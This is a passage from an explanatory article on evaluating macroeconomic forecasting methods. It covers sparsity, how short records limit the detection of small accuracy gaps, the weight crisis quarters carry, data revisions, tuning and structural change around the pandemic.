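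In their macroeconomic test, this method produced substantially better forecasts than shrinkage alone. The result supports a particular kind of sparsity, because the rule applies separately to each coefficient's starting value and to the size of its drift. Small drifts accumulate. If a coefficient moves each quarter by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.01, its total movement over 200 quarters has a standard deviation of 0.14. Setting such drifts to zero could improve forecasts considerably even if most predictors stayed in the equation.

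### Targets with a near-direct predictor

Sparse equations are most likely to forecast well when one or two series almost measure the target in advance. For example, builders need a permit before they start a house, and people who lose their jobs file for benefits before they appear in the unemployment figures. Goulet Coulombe measured each series' importance by shuffling its values and recording how much the forecast errors grew. Before the pandemic, building permits were by far the most important predictor of housing starts one quarter ahead, mostly through the linear terms. New benefit claims also helped predict unemployment, again linearly.

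For unemployment two quarters ahead, the emphasis moved to financial series and banks' willingness to lend. This fits the idea that predictors that measure the target almost directly matter most at short horizons, though the evidence comes from one variable.

The study of a central bank's conversations with firms, which found a sparse signal for current wage growth, may be a similar case. Firms that talk about pay are close to reporting wage growth directly, so a few text indicators could contain most of the information. By contrast, no single monthly series comes close to measuring next year's industrial production. Sparsity in estimates of the current quarter is therefore weak evidence for sparsity in forecasts a year ahead.

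### Small gaps and short records

Two reasonable methods typically differ by a few per cent in mean squared error, and macroeconomic records are too short to measure differences that small. In Stock and Watson's test, the median gap between Bayesian model averaging and the five-component model was 3%. If the true difference were 3% and the two methods had Gaussian errors with a correlation of 0.95, a forecaster would need about 1,700 independent quarters, or more than 400 years of data, for an even chance of finding the difference significant at the 5% level.

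| Quarters in the test | True gap with an even chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 13 (2022 to early 2025) | 34% |
| 51 (2007 to 2019) | 17% |
| 96 (1985 to 2008) | 12% |
| 1,700 | 3% |

The 51 quarters provide less evidence than 51 independent observations would, because successive four-quarter forecasts overlap. The period contains only about twelve separate years and one recession. A method that happened to suit the 2008 financial crisis could therefore rank first over the whole period without being better in general.

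Testing forecasting methods on more variables adds less evidence than it seems to. Output, employment and industrial production fall together in a recession, so a method that predicts one of these falls will usually do well on all three. Stock and Watson's 143 series therefore provide far fewer than 143 independent tests.

### Crises dominate the averages

Mean squared error gives a few extreme quarters a great deal of weight. Suppose a method has an error of 1 in each of 50 normal quarters and an error of 8 in one crisis quarter. The crisis quarter accounts for 56% of the sum of squared errors. A second method with errors 10% larger in every normal quarter but an error of 7 in the crisis would have the lower mean squared error.

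In Goulet Coulombe's results for GDP growth four quarters ahead after the pandemic, ridge had a root mean squared error 0.66 times the autoregression's, a 56% reduction in mean squared error. But its average absolute error was 0.96 times the autoregression's. Most of the apparent gain came from a few quarters in which the autoregression's forecasts were far off. Despite the large reduction in mean squared error, the Diebold–Mariano statistic was only 0.88, far from significant.

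When the benchmark fails in this way, almost any method that avoids its worst errors looks good. Goulet Coulombe advises reading the post-pandemic ratios for unemployment and industrial production as rankings of the methods, not as evidence that any of them forecast well.

Extreme quarters also affect estimation. After the pandemic began, Chi and colleagues' forecasts became erratic when they fitted their models by minimising squared errors, but stayed stable when they minimised absolute errors. In such periods, the choice of loss function may therefore matter as much as the choice between ridge and a factor model.

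### Different data, different choices

Most comparisons use figures that forecasters did not have at the time. Chi and colleagues do not account for data revisions or publication delays. Goulet Coulombe allows for delays by using the previous quarter's values for 37 slowly published series, but the data still include later revisions. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters had only the early figures, so a model estimated on revised data has an advantage over them. If the model beats the survey, that is weaker evidence than if the survey beats the model.

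Data revisions could also change the ranking of the statistical methods, because an equation with few predictors is more exposed to errors in any one series. Tests on revised data may therefore overstate the accuracy of sparse equations, especially those that rely on a heavily revised series.

Studies also differ in what they forecast and which predictors they use. For prices, Stock and Watson forecast the change in inflation, while Goulet Coulombe forecast inflation itself. Goulet Coulombe also added moving averages of each predictor, so ridge can spread a persistent effect across a larger number of highly correlated series. A ranking of methods from one study may not hold in the other, even for the same country and years.

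Tuning also affects the results of these comparisons. Chi and colleagues estimated about 11,500 combinations of settings and used twenty years of forecasts to choose among them. Few studies tune every method that thoroughly, and a poorly tuned method can forecast worse than the others for reasons unrelated to sparsity. The choice of estimation window matters too, as the study of GDP components showed.

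### When relationships change

Comparing forecasts over a longer period would support firmer conclusions if the economy stayed the same, but the economy is more likely to change over a longer period. Using cross-validation on data from 1960 to 2008, Stock and Watson found that the five-component model beat the autoregression for more than 75% of the series one quarter ahead. In the forecasts for 1985 to 2008, the share was 59%. De Mol and colleagues had earlier found an even sharper break in the mid-1980s in their monthly forecasts.

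However, the gaps between the methods hardly changed. Stock and Watson found that the shrinkage methods' errors relative to the five-component model were about the same in both periods. The predictors as a group became less useful, which affected the methods about equally.

The pandemic also changed which individual predictors were useful. Building permits, the best predictor of housing starts before 2020, made Goulet Coulombe's forecasts worse afterwards. The ratio of inventories to sales and a measure of job vacancies became the most useful series. For industrial production, the output of non-durable materials had been a reliable warning of recession, but after 2022 it signalled a recession that did not happen.

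This change would have affected a short equation built on permits more than a forecast that spread its weight over many series. But spreading the weight does not help when many series are misleading at once, as they were in 2022. The factor model averaged over the whole panel, and its error for housing starts one quarter ahead was still 2.42 times the autoregression's.
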